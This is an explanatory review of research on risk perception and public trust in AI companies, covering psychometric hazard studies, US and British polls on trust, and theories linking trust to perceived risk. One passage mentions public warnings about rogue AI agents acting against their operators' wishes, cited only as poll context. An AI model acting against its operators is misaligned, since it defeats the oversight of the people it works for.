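# How distrust of AI developers shapes public risk perception and safety policy

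## How psychologists measure perceived risk and trust

Risk perception is the branch of psychology that studies how dangerous people judge things to be, and why their judgements often differ from the estimates of engineers and statisticians. It developed in the 1970s through research on nuclear power and chemicals. Since the 1990s much of it has dealt with trust, including whether people fear a technology more when they have little trust in those who run it. The same question now arises about AI companies, the firms that build the most capable AI models. Most people in the United States and Britain say they distrust these companies, which may affect how much they fear AI and which policies they support.

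The usual account is that distrust affects policy through a chain of causes. An event such as an accident or a broken promise lowers trust in a company. Lower trust raises perceived risk, which is how dangerous people rate the technology when researchers ask them. People who see more danger want more outside oversight of the company, through rules, inspections or powers to stop it. They also stop believing the company's public claims that a model or practice is safe enough. Eventually politicians respond and the law changes. Each step is plausible, but any could fail. Someone might distrust a company without thinking its product dangerous, or think the product dangerous and still not want a new law. Testing the chain therefore requires separate measures of trust and perceived risk, and psychologists developed the measure of risk first.

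### Scoring a hazard

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) set the model for what is now called the psychometric paradigm, in which researchers ask people to rate many hazards on many qualities, then look for patterns that explain which hazards they fear. Members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands rated 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and vaccinations to handguns and nuclear power. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 75 American adults from an online labour market, keeping the list and wording as close to the original as they could.

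The procedure has several steps. In the 2013 survey, 33 people put the 30 hazards in order by the risk of dying, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice as risky. The other 42 did the same for benefits to society. Everyone then judged whether each hazard's present risk was acceptable and, if it was not, how many times safer the hazard would have to become. Last came nine seven-point scales for the qualities of each risk. These are the average ratings for two sources of radiation, with 7 as the end named in the left-hand column:

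| Quality of the risk | Nuclear power | X-rays | Mean of all 30 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.08 | 3.86 | 2.85 |
| Delayed in its effects | 4.39 | 5.74 | 3.59 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 3.59 | 3.89 | 2.99 |
| Unknown to science | 2.47 | 2.32 | 2.40 |
| Controllable by those exposed | 2.19 | 3.52 | 4.32 |
| Old and familiar | 3.73 | 4.90 | 5.33 |
| Catastrophic (kills many at once) | 5.97 | 2.01 | 3.19 |
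| Dreaded | 5.28 | 2.49 | 2.84 |
| Likely to be fatal | 5.71 | 3.19 | 4.16 |

One group of people gave nuclear power a score of 64 for overall perceived risk and X-rays a score of 20. They wanted nuclear power to be 2.5 times safer and thought X-rays could be slightly riskier. Dividing each risk score by the improvement they wanted gives the level of risk they would accept, which was nearly the same for nuclear power (25.5) and X-rays (24.1). On these very small numbers, people held both to about the same standard but believed nuclear power was much further from meeting it.

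The widest gap in the table is on catastrophic potential, and older data suggest how much it matters. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked people to estimate deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a 1 in 2 million chance of happening in any given year.

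Nine ratings per hazard are hard to compare, but many of them are correlated. People who rate a hazard as involuntary, for instance, usually rate it as uncontrollable too. Factor analysis is a statistical method that uses these correlations to reduce many scales to a few underlying dimensions, and in these studies it yields two. Dread risk combines catastrophic potential, lack of control, fatal consequences and gut-level fear. Unknown risk combines newness, delayed effects and poor understanding, both by science and by the people exposed. (In the 1978 paper, the dimensions were named "severity" and "technological risk" and divided the nine scales somewhat differently.) Each hazard then gets a score on both dimensions. Nuclear power was an outlier on both in 1978. By 2013 it was still extreme on dread but ranked only tenth of the 30 hazards on unknown risk.

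Fox-Glassman and Weber found a correlation of 0.83 between the 1978 and 2013 rankings of perceived risk, which is high for two small and rather different samples taken 35 years apart. A correlation ranges from −1, where one quantity always falls as the other rises, through 0, where there is no consistent straight-line relation, to 1, where they rise together. The two dimensions together accounted for 60 percent of the differences in perceived risk between hazards.

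In the replication, higher dread went with higher perceived risk, as expected, but hazards that scored as more unknown had *lower* perceived risk. Handguns, smoking and motor vehicles are familiar, and people know that they kill. This result is evidence against the assumption that an unfamiliar technology is frightening because it is unfamiliar. It does not show that novelty reassures people, since the list contained nothing that was really new in 2013 and the raters thought science understood all 30 risks fairly well.

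The 2013 results also complicate Slovic's report, in an overview discussed below, that people want stricter regulation of hazards that rank higher on dread. In 1978 perceived risk correlated at 0.66 to 0.75 with how much safer people wanted a hazard to be. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with 30 hazards. Handguns had the highest perceived risk of all, but the average respondent wanted almost no reduction in it.

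### Where AI falls on the scales

AI was not on the 1978 list, and writers on the subject often assume how people would rate it. For example, *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), a study of American adults, takes as a premise, not a finding, that AI is prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability. Researchers who have asked the public to rate AI have mostly asked about risk and benefit directly.

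In the largest study of this kind, the German *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next decade, such as "AI raises living standards", and gave each of 1,100 people a random 15 of them. Respondents used six-point scales to rate how likely each development was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how good or bad overall. Across the statements, perceived risk had a standardised coefficient of −0.50 on the overall rating, and perceived usefulness had one of 0.71. This means that if people thought two developments equally useful but rated one a standard deviation riskier, the riskier one would score about half a standard deviation worse overall.

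A follow-up, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), compared these answers with those of 119 academic AI experts. On a scale from −100 to 100, average perceived risk was 34.7 for the public and 19.3 for the experts, while average perceived benefit was −5.2 for the public and 15.3 for the experts. The public also thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control. The researchers recruited the experts through their own academic networks and by emailing conference presenters and people who had recently published on AI, and most of those who took part lived in Germany, so the size of the gap deserves less weight than its direction.

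Among the German public, perceived risk and perceived benefit correlated at −0.64, so people who saw more risk tended to see less benefit. They may not have weighed one against the other. *The Psychology of risk*, Slovic's 2010 overview of the field, describes experiments in which telling people about the benefits of nuclear power lowered their estimate of its risks, although the information did not concern risk. Slovic's explanation is that people base both judgements on a general feeling of like or dislike. A general dislike of AI could likewise account for any correlation between trust and perceived risk, by making people both distrust the companies and fear their products.

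In *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, Michel and Siegrist (2026) surveyed 923 adults in Switzerland in March 2025 about 17 tasks that AI might perform. Participants rated how high the risk would be if errors occurred, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 72 for medical diagnosis, 71 for both court judgments and driving, 28 for writing a novel, and 25 for composing a song. Because ratings vary so much by task, a single risk score for "AI" is hard to interpret.

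The harms of AI differ in kind as well as size. A biased hiring tool hurts people one at a time, whereas a loss of human control over AI might kill many at once, and only the second resembles nuclear power on the scale for catastrophe. People seem able to keep both in mind. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants to test whether talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. The University of Zurich reported that people who read apocalyptic warnings stayed just as alert to the problems AI already causes.

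None of these surveys had people rate AI on the nine original scales. AI has a reputation as a hazard high in both dread and unknown risk. This is a reasonable guess, at least for the catastrophic scenarios, but the evidence is indirect.

### Trust in what, and in whom

The psychometric paradigm explains why people fear one hazard more than another, but it is less useful for explaining why two people disagree about the same hazard. *Risk Perception* (2020), a review by Michael Siegrist and Joseph Árvai, therefore covers research on the characteristics of the people judging and the mental shortcuts they use, as well as research on hazards. Trust is both a personal characteristic and a mental shortcut, since it varies from person to person and can stand in for knowledge that people lack.

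Trust entered the field partly through the contrast in the table above. In *The perception gap*, Slovic (2012) points out that the public in the United States and elsewhere consistently sees nuclear power and nuclear waste as high risks and medical X-rays as a much lower one. Most radiation experts worry less than the public about nuclear power and waste, and more about X-rays. The public's fear therefore cannot be of radiation itself. Slovic argues that acceptance depends on trust in whoever manages the technology and on its direct benefits. Patients generally trust the doctors who order X-rays and get a diagnosis in return. People who live near nuclear plants have not trusted the industry in the same way.

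This comparison is suggestive, but it cannot isolate the effect of trust, because nuclear power and X-rays also differ in catastrophic potential, control and deadliness, and the nine scales contain no question about trust. A comparison of countries comes somewhat closer. Slovic reports that the French were at least as worried about nuclear power as Americans were, yet France got about 80 percent of its electricity from it. The French had more trust in the scientists, companies and officials responsible, but they also saw a greater need for nuclear power and were more willing to leave decisions to experts. If trust made the difference, it made people more willing to live with the danger but did not make the danger seem smaller to them.

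Trust in this literature means willingness to rely on a risk manager, the person or body responsible for keeping a hazard safe, such as a company or a regulator. Its two forms are competence-based trust, the belief that the risk manager can keep the hazard safe, and value-based trust, the belief that the risk manager means well and shares one's values. A person can have one without the other. For example, someone may think an AI company's engineers are capable of testing a model but still expect its executives to release it early because a rival is about to release its own. Better test results would do little for that person's trust. A government agency with good intentions but no technical staff might be trusted for its values but not its competence.

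Measures of trust also need to distinguish who or what is being trusted. A person can rely on a chatbot's answers every day, distrust the company that sells it, and trust a regulator to make the company follow the rules. Surveys that measure only "trust in AI" may therefore miss what people think of the companies.

Michel and Siegrist were unusually careful to separate trust in AI, distrust of AI, and trust in the people in charge of it. They measured trust in AI with statements such as "AI makes fair decisions", and distrust with two statements about whether AI can intentionally do bad things or give wrong advice. Three more statements covered whether one can trust information from AI providers, whether the authorities can regulate AI, and whether they will punish misuse. People with more trust in providers and authorities also had more trust in AI, and people with more trust in AI wanted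 it to play a larger part in the 17 tasks. Suspicion of AI's intentions made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people choose where to use AI by its competence, which seems plausible for a choice about a tool. The result is weak evidence about distrust of AI companies, because the survey did not ask about their intentions.

The survey's score for trust in the people in charge also averages companies and regulators together, so it cannot distinguish someone who distrusts both from someone who distrusts companies and looks to government for protection. Those two people might want quite different laws. A conjoint experiment is one way to find out what they want. In it, people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, such as two AI laws that differ in who inspects the companies, how large the fines are and what the scheme costs. Because the features vary at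 random, researchers can measure how much the choice of inspector matters by comparing how often people choose laws with a government inspector and laws with a company's own inspector.

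## How much the public trusts AI companies, and whether trust is falling

Showing that trust in AI companies is falling requires asking similar samples the same question at different dates, and few pollsters have done this. A single poll can show only how low trust is at the time. Writers on AI often confuse low trust with falling trust when they describe public trust in the industry as collapsing. For example, Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, concludes from a new poll that the more people see of AI, the less they trust it.

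### How low trust is

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), a national poll of US adults released on 30 September, found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Asked how much trust they had in these leaders, 45 percent said none at all, 29 percent said not so much, 21 percent said some and 3 percent said a lot. Although the poll came soon after public warnings about rogue AI agents (AI systems that act against their operators' wishes), 52 percent of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about the agents themselves.

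In a YouGov poll conducted on 17–22 September 2026, most Britons had negative opinions of AI companies, but tobacco and gambling companies were far more unpopular (*How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*). *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) put the share who were not fans of AI companies at three in five. Someone could dislike an AI company without distrusting it, for example because they resent its effect on jobs.

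American surveys give a similar ranking. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) uses data from the polling firm Morning Consult, which tracks about 3,200 brands in the United States across 198 categories. Among people who had heard of a given AI brand, an average of 25.5 percent distrusted it, the tenth-highest figure of any category. The average was 32.2 percent for tobacco, 29.2 percent for chemicals and 25.4 percent for social media. AI companies, like companies in some other industries, therefore have a poor reputation in both countries.

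### How wording moves the figures

A quarter of people distrust the average AI brand, while three quarters distrust the leaders of AI companies. Much of this gap comes from differences in what pollsters ask about and which answers they offer. The table compares those results with two other American surveys, YouGov's *AI* (2026), with 1,099 respondents, and YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), with 2,177. All figures are percentages of US adults, and the remainder had no opinion.

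| Object of the question | Pollster and date (2026) | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 24 | 74 |
| AI, to make ethical decisions | YouGov, March–April | 23 | 64 |
| AI in general | Laughlin, May | 37 | 63 |
| Technology companies, to use technology responsibly | YouGov, February–March | 47 | 46 |
| OpenAI, to do the right thing | Laughlin, March–April | 32 | 23 |
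| Anthropic, to do the right thing | Laughlin, March–April | 17 | 9 |

More Americans trust OpenAI than distrust it, and the same is true of Anthropic. But 44 percent had no opinion of OpenAI and 73 percent had none of Anthropic, whereas only about 2 percent gave no answer when Quinnipiac asked about the industry's leaders. Many people seem to express distrust of those leaders even though they know little about any particular company.

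Morning Consult also asked people which statements about US AI companies they agreed with, and the results support this reading. Only 12 percent agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, but only 28 percent agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60 percent endorsed neither statement. Quinnipiac's 74 percent probably includes many people who have doubts about AI leaders but no firm view.

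Measured trust also depends on which label a poll uses. GlobeScan's *Why AI Companies Face Uneven Societal Trust across Markets* reports that "technology and computer companies" rank among the top five sectors for reputation in both Britain and the United States, while AI companies rank much lower. A poll about technology companies is therefore a poor substitute for one about AI companies, although AI companies do not always score lower. When Morning Consult asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly, AI companies had a net score of −14 (the share saying yes minus the share saying no) and "large tech companies" had −18. The word "large" alone may have lowered the tech companies' score.

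People trust AI products more than the firms that make them. In the United States, ChatGPT had a net trust score of 18 in Morning Consult's tracking, about twice that of its maker, OpenAI. A plausible explanation is that a product's name makes people think about whether it works, which is closer to what risk researchers call competence-based trust, while the word "leaders" makes them think about what those leaders want, which is closer to value-based trust. None of these comparisons is a controlled test, because the pollsters also used different answer scales and dates. A better test would randomly assign the wordings within one survey.

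### Whether trust has fallen

Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for trust in AI leaders, so its 74 percent cannot show whether trust has fallen. But it asked in both March and September whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53 percent expected more harm, about the same as in March, despite the warnings about rogue agents in between. This is some evidence against a sudden loss of confidence over the summer.

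There is no good baseline for the British result either. The nearest is YouGov's *How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies* (2025), a question put to 5,697 adults in January 2025. It described the firms as "technology companies that create artificial intelligence (AI) models", which may have raised their ratings somewhat because of people's goodwill towards technology companies.

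A better guide to the trend is the annual survey that Gallup runs with Bentley University. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 but still somewhat above the levels of 2023 and 2024. The question covers any business that uses AI, such as a bank or a retailer, so it measures trust in AI companies only indirectly. In the same survey, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026, so opinion worsened sharply if measured from 2025 but barely changed if measured from 2023.

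Morning Consult's brand tracking comes closer to the companies themselves. It asks people whether they trust each brand to do the right thing, and its net trust score is the share who trust the brand minus the share who distrust it. Between April 2025 and April 2026, seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust in the United States:

| Brand | Change in net trust, in points |
|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | +6.0 |
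| Anthropic | +1.4 |
| Apple Intelligence | +1.2 |
| Microsoft Copilot | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek | −1.5 |
| OpenAI | −2.2 |
| Character.AI | −2.5 |
| Meta AI | −5.0 |
| Perplexity | −5.4 |
| xAI | −5.5 |

Most of the declines were small. Of the seven brands that lost trust, four lost 2.5 points or less, and the simple average of all ten changes is a loss of 1.4 points. The average score rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to about 12 in October, then dropped to 8.5 by April 2026. Americans trusted AI brands less than they had six months earlier, but slightly more than at the start of the series. Laughlin notes that the downturn coincided with news of privacy and mental-health incidents involving chatbots, the spread of deepfakes, and layoffs that technology companies attributed to AI. The tracking data cannot show which of these stories, if any, changed opinion.

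In the Morning Consult data, trust fell most steeply for AI in general. The share of Americans who did not trust AI at all rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 36 percent in May 2026. Most of that shift came from people who had trusted AI "some", a group that shrank from 28 to 22 percent.

Tangermann relied on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, in which 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. This is a large increase in concern, but the question was not about trust or companies. Two surveys five years apart also don't show when the change happened, and Gallup's figures suggest that much of it may have happened by 2023. If trust in AI companies fell steeply before 2023, the Gallup and Morning Consult series began too late to show it.

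Changes of a few points deserve some caution because individuals' answers are not very stable. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel of 1,241 Americans interviewed in February–March and again in June–July. Their two answers about AI's future effect on the country correlated at only 0.64. Nationally, 42 percent expected a negative effect in the spring and 39 percent in the summer, a difference well within sampling error. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose by 12 points. Resistance to the industry can evidently grow quickly without a matching change in how people rate the technology.

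The decline is much clearer among young adults. In Gallup's survey, the share of adults aged 18 to 29 with at least some trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30 to 20 percent in a year, and the share with none rose from 29 to 41 percent. In the Morning Consult data, Generation Z had the lowest net trust in AI brands of any group, at 4.1, compared with 17.7 for millennials.

Survey results differ on whether Democrats or Republicans are losing trust faster. Morning Consult's average for Democrats fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while the Republican average stayed near 18. Axios (2026) reported a similar split over OpenAI, whose reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026. Gallup, however, found its largest one-year drop among Republicans, from 41 to 35 percent, though they remained the most trusting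 group. Gallup asked about businesses in general, and people's loyalties to those may differ from their loyalties to AI companies.

British evidence on the trend is thinner and mixed. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports that the share of Britons who saw more benefits than drawbacks in products using AI fell from 46 percent in 2023 to 38 percent in 2026. When YouGov asked British adults in December 2025 whether their trust in AI had changed over the past year, 24 percent said it had fallen, 20 percent said it had risen, and half reported no change. ChatGPT's net trust score in Britain rose 4.6 points in the year to April 2026.

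### Why people use products from companies they distrust

In the United States, self-reported use of AI chatbots rose from 31 percent in May 2024 to 49 percent in April 2026, according to Laughlin. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half the public uses AI every week despite worries about privacy and trust. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reported that 48 percent of the public would rather avoid AI-based technologies altogether. Some of those people must be using AI anyway, perhaps because an employer expects it or because it is built into software they already have.

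To use a chatbot, people need only believe that it will help with the task at hand, as Michel and Siegrist's Swiss results suggested. Someone who asks for help with a letter can read the result before sending it, without having to believe what the company's chief executive says about safety. In the Morning Consult survey, 31 percent of Americans agreed that AI companies make information easier to access, but only 13 percent agreed that the companies are upfront about their products' limitations and risks.

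People also trust themselves to use AI responsibly. When Morning Consult asked who could be trusted to do so, "yourself" scored +16, the highest of the 16 answers and 30 points above AI companies. Users with that view may think the danger comes mainly from what others do with AI.

National averages can also combine groups with different views of AI. In the Annenberg panel, 54 percent of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. Total use can therefore rise because enthusiasts use AI more, while trust falls among people who rarely use it. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Gallup notes that Generation Z has become more negative about AI despite adopting it.

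AI use may not keep growing. Between the two waves of the Annenberg survey, the share of Americans using AI almost every day fell from 22 to 16 percent, and the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16 to 21 percent. Summer holidays may account for some of this, and a single four-month comparison does not establish a trend. But if distrust does eventually put people off AI products, a decline in use like this one would be the first sign.

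### Trust outside the English-speaking countries

Net trust in ChatGPT is much higher in parts of Africa, South America and Asia than in the United States and Britain. Morning Consult tracks ChatGPT in 28 countries, more than any other AI brand. In April 2026, ChatGPT's net trust scores ranged from 3 in Canada to 80 in Nigeria. They averaged 62 in three African countries, 51 in three South American countries and 50 in eight Asian countries, compared with 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 7 in Australia.

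Sweden and the Netherlands, both at about 10, trusted ChatGPT less than Britain did, and France (20) and Japan (21) were close to the United States. These scores do not quite fit Laughlin's conclusion that distrust is almost entirely limited to the English-speaking developed world. The conclusion fits the direction of change better. Among the 15 countries with published one-year changes for ChatGPT, trust fell only in the United States (by 1.4 points), Canada (3.1) and Australia (6.5). It rose by 11 points in Indonesia, 10 in India and 8 in Brazil. Trust in Gemini rose in all 15, including by 31 points in Vietnam. None of the 15 countries was in Africa, so the data show high trust there but not whether it is rising.

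These scores are for a product, and people tend to rate products more generously than companies. But GlobeScan asked about AI companies as a sector and found a similar pattern across countries, with high rankings in China and Kenya and low ones in Britain and the United States. In Japan, trust and use have both grown, and ChatGPT and Gemini each increased their share of users by more than 15 percentage points over the year.

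Trust in AI companies is not collapsing worldwide. In the United States it is low, and it slipped by a few points between 2025 and 2026 after a period of slow improvement. The only drop that could fairly be called a collapse was among young Americans, whose trust in businesses' use of AI fell by a third in one year. In Britain, opinion of the companies is poor, but no repeated survey question shows whether it used to be better.

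## How trust in the people managing a hazard affects perceived risk

Surveys regularly find that people who distrust those managing a hazard also see the hazard as more dangerous. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of Americans, found the same pattern for AI, with a correlation of −0.39 between trust in AI companies and perceived risk. Such a correlation could have several causes, and the difference matters to AI companies. If distrust makes people see more danger, a scandal at one company could make AI itself seem more dangerous, and better conduct could make it seem safer. But if people distrust the companies because they already dislike AI, better conduct might change very little.

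Psychologists have proposed three main explanations for the link between trust and perceived risk. People may rely on trust because they lack knowledge of the hazard, or because they lack control over it. Alternatively, their trust and fear may both come from a general feeling about the technology.

### Trust as a substitute for knowledge

Most people cannot work out for themselves whether a food preservative is safe, but they can form an opinion of the authorities that regulate it. If the authorities seem competent, people may conclude that the preservative is probably safe. People who know a hazard well don't need this shortcut. Trust should therefore be associated with lower perceived risk among people who know little about a hazard, and make little difference among those who know a lot.

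Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked 91 American students to rate the risks and benefits of 25 hazards, their trust in the authorities managing each one, and their own knowledge of it. As predicted, trust correlated strongly with perceived risk for hazards the students knew little about, but not significantly for those they knew well. When the researchers held trust constant, the usual inverse correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit also shrank. They took this as a sign that trust influences both judgements, although the same thing would happen if all three ratings came from a general liking or dislike of the hazard.

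Some people form opinions about technologies they don't understand, but many who lack knowledge seem to put off judging a hazard instead of relying on trust. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Trust more important than knowledge when people assess the risks of nanotechnology*, 90 percent of respondents to one survey knew little or nothing about nanotechnology, while 34 percent had an opinion on its risks and 41 percent on its benefits. Self-rated knowledge did not explain who saw more risk.

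The 2000 study became a standard explanation of why trust matters, but its sample was small for detecting a difference between two correlations. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) repeated it with 1,070 people and preregistered their main analysis. The participants were 446 Americans from an online panel and 624 students at universities in Germany and the Netherlands. Each person rated 33 hazards, the original 25 plus eight more, on seven-point scales.

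The trust question asked how much confidence people had in the authorities regulating each hazard. It did not ask about companies, and AI was not on the list. The closest item was social media. These are the average ratings for seven of the hazards:

| Hazard | Perceived risk | Trust in authorities | Felt knowledge | Personal control (4 = as much as wanted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6.02 | 2.64 | 5.45 | 2.01 |
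| Nuclear power | 4.57 | 3.85 | 4.11 | 2.10 |
| Social media | 4.39 | 2.77 | 5.69 | 3.59 |
| Asteroid impacts | 3.92 | 3.18 | 3.00 | 2.03 |
| Biotechnology | 3.16 | 4.27 | 3.15 | 2.75 |
| X-rays | 2.94 | 4.86 | 4.02 | 3.24 |
| Bicycles | 2.23 | 4.95 | 5.30 | 4.09 |
| Mean of all 33 | 3.88 | 4.03 | 4.20 | 2.97 |

Slovic's contrast between nuclear power and X-rays still held. People felt about equally well informed about the two, but they had a full point more confidence in the authorities regulating X-rays and thought X-rays were much less risky. They also felt more in control of X-rays, so this comparison, like Slovic's, cannot isolate the effect of trust.

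People who trusted the authorities more on average across the 33 hazards also gave lower average risk ratings (correlation of −0.22). People also tended to see less risk in the particular hazards for which they trusted the authorities more than they usually did (standardised coefficient of −0.16).

Trust was more strongly associated with lower perceived risk when people felt better informed about a hazard, the opposite of what Siegrist and Cvetkovich had found. The coefficient for trust was −0.15 for hazards about which people felt relatively uninformed (one standard deviation below their own average) and −0.18 for those about which they felt relatively well informed. The direction of this difference stayed the same when the researchers used only the original 25 hazards and when they used the original, simpler method of analysis. In the main analysis of perceived benefits, trust had a coefficient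 of 0.16, and knowledge did not significantly change it.

The difference between −0.15 and −0.18 is too small to matter much in practice, and only a very large study could have detected it. The replication is good evidence that well-informed people rely on trust about as much as everyone else does, which contradicts the original prediction that trust would stop mattering to them. It doesn't establish that they rely on trust more than others do.

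Pauer and colleagues suggest that the 2000 result may have been a false positive from a small sample. They also consider that people may have changed, because anyone can now look up a hazard online and feel informed enough to judge it without the authorities. Choosing between these explanations is hard without data from the years in between. The pattern also differed by hazard. Asteroid impacts fitted the original prediction and bicycles showed the reverse, so the idea may hold for some hazards that people know only from what others tell them.

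AI is hard to class as either a hazard people feel they understand or one they don't. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may feel well informed about AI while knowing nothing about how its maker tests for dangerous behaviour. In the study, social media scored among the highest for felt knowledge and among the lowest for trust. If people come to see AI the same way, few will feel ignorant enough for the knowledge explanation to apply.

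### Trust as a substitute for control

A cyclist worried about traffic can slow down or take another road, but a person who lives near a nuclear plant can do little about the reactor and depends on the people who run it. According to compensatory control theory, people who cannot control a threat themselves look to a more powerful person or institution to control it for them. How safe they feel should then depend on how much they trust that person or institution.

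Pauer and colleagues found some support for this idea. They asked people whether they had less personal control over each hazard than they wanted, about the right amount, or more. The coefficient for trust was −0.13 where people felt they had relatively little control and −0.10 where they felt they had relatively more. The difference was larger for hazards that people encountered often, with coefficients of −0.27 when control was low and −0.20 when it was high. For hazards that people rarely encountered, the coefficient was −0.17 in both cases.

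The researchers had mentioned control only vaguely in their advance plan, and they treat these results as exploratory. Anyone who looks through 33 hazards and several personal characteristics after the main prediction has failed is likely to find some pattern, so a new study would have to confirm this pattern. But three of the same researchers had reported a similar result in 2022 from studies of COVID-19, meat consumption and climate change, where trust in the authorities was related to perceived risk only among people who felt they lacked control.

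In those earlier studies, trust in industry did not predict perceived risk. If the same is true of AI, falling trust in AI companies might have little effect on perceived risk, and falling trust in government might have more. But the comparison is imperfect. An AI company largely decides for itself when a model is safe enough to release, so people may depend on it as they depend on the authorities during an epidemic.

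### A general feeling behind both ratings

The third explanation extends Slovic's idea that people judge a hazard's risks and benefits by whether they generally like or dislike it. If their feeling about genetically modified food also shapes how much they trust its regulators, their trust and perceived risk will be correlated even though neither caused the other.

Psychologists call this reliance on feeling the affect heuristic. Finucane et al. (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, found that the inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit became stronger when people had to answer quickly, as would be expected if they were relying on feeling instead of careful thought. They also ran an experiment of the kind Slovic described, in which new information about a technology changed people's ratings of both its risk and its benefit.

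Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second of these experiments with 1,552 American and British adults. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, then rated them again. Describing the benefits as large lowered perceived risk by an average of 0.62 points. Describing the risks as high lowered perceived benefit by 1.01 points, and describing them as low raised it by 0.74.

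One of the four predictions failed. Texts that described the benefits as small made people see less benefit, as intended, but not more risk. Efendic and colleagues also caution that nobody has shown that the effect works through feelings. People might instead reason that society would not keep using a technology so widely if it were dangerous as well as useless. The experiment also did not measure trust, so it supports only part of the explanation.

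Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared two models of trust using three sets of British survey data on genetically modified food. In the first, trust in regulation helped determine whether people found the food acceptable. In the second, trust was one expression of people's general evaluation of the food. The data fit the second model better, and this general evaluation accounted for much of what perceived risk, perceived benefit, trust and acceptability had in common. However, model fit is weak evidence of causal direction, because a model with the causes in the wrong order can also fit survey answers well.

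Some findings on AI seem to reflect a general feeling about it. Tampere University's *New study examines trust in artificial intelligence and its developers* describes a survey in 12 countries in which trust in AI was closely related to trust in the companies behind it. Good experiences with AI were associated with trust in every country. A pleasant chatbot could make people like everything connected with AI, including its maker, but satisfied customers also have a sensible reason to trust the supplier.

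In their German comparison of AI experts and the public, Brauner and colleagues found an inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit in both groups. They point out that a powerful AI system could easily be both very useful and very dangerous, and suggest that people bring the two ratings into line to avoid holding conflicting views. If ignorance alone caused this pattern, the experts should have been less prone to it. The experts did, however, give risk less weight than the public did when judging AI overall.

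An American experiment tested the direction of the relationship more directly by varying the technology people read about and measuring their trust. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* reports that people tended to mistrust scientific advances involving AI. Their trust depended on their fear or excitement and on how much they expected society to benefit, but not on their prior knowledge of AI or science. The general-feeling explanation predicts this result, but trust in a scientific advance differs from trust in a company.

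Two other AI studies fit the explanation badly. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) surveyed 10,294 Chinese adults and separated several kinds of trust in automated technology. People who believed such technology means well saw less risk in AI. People who were more willing to trust it in general saw both more benefit and more risk. Simply liking AI should have raised perceived benefit and lowered perceived risk. The researchers think people who are open to a technology pay more attention to it and so notice its dangers as well as its uses.

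*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reports that confidence in the abilities of AI systems that help people make decisions was associated with lower perceived risk, while emotional trust in them was associated with slightly higher perceived risk. If warm feelings explained ratings of both trust and risk, emotional trust should have been associated with lower perceived risk. Both studies count against a purely emotional explanation, but they measured trust in the technology rather than in AI companies, so they don't support the claim that distrust of the companies causes fear.

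### How much of perceived risk trust accounts for

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, objected that all these explanations addressed a fairly weak relationship. In *Limits of Knowledge and the Limited Importance of Trust* (2001), he put the typical correlation between trust and perceived risk at only about 0.3. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that is associated with variation in the other, so 0.3 corresponds to 9 percent. The share is about 5 percent for the replication, which found a correlation of −0.22, and about 15 percent for the American AI survey mentioned above.

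In the replication, people's average trust had a standard deviation of 1.00, and their average perceived risk had a standard deviation of 0.79. Someone whose trust was one point lower would therefore be expected to rate the hazards about 0.17 points riskier (0.22 × 0.79). The gap in perceived risk between nuclear power and X-rays was 1.63 points, more than nine times as large, so the kind of hazard matters far more than how much a person trusts the authorities.

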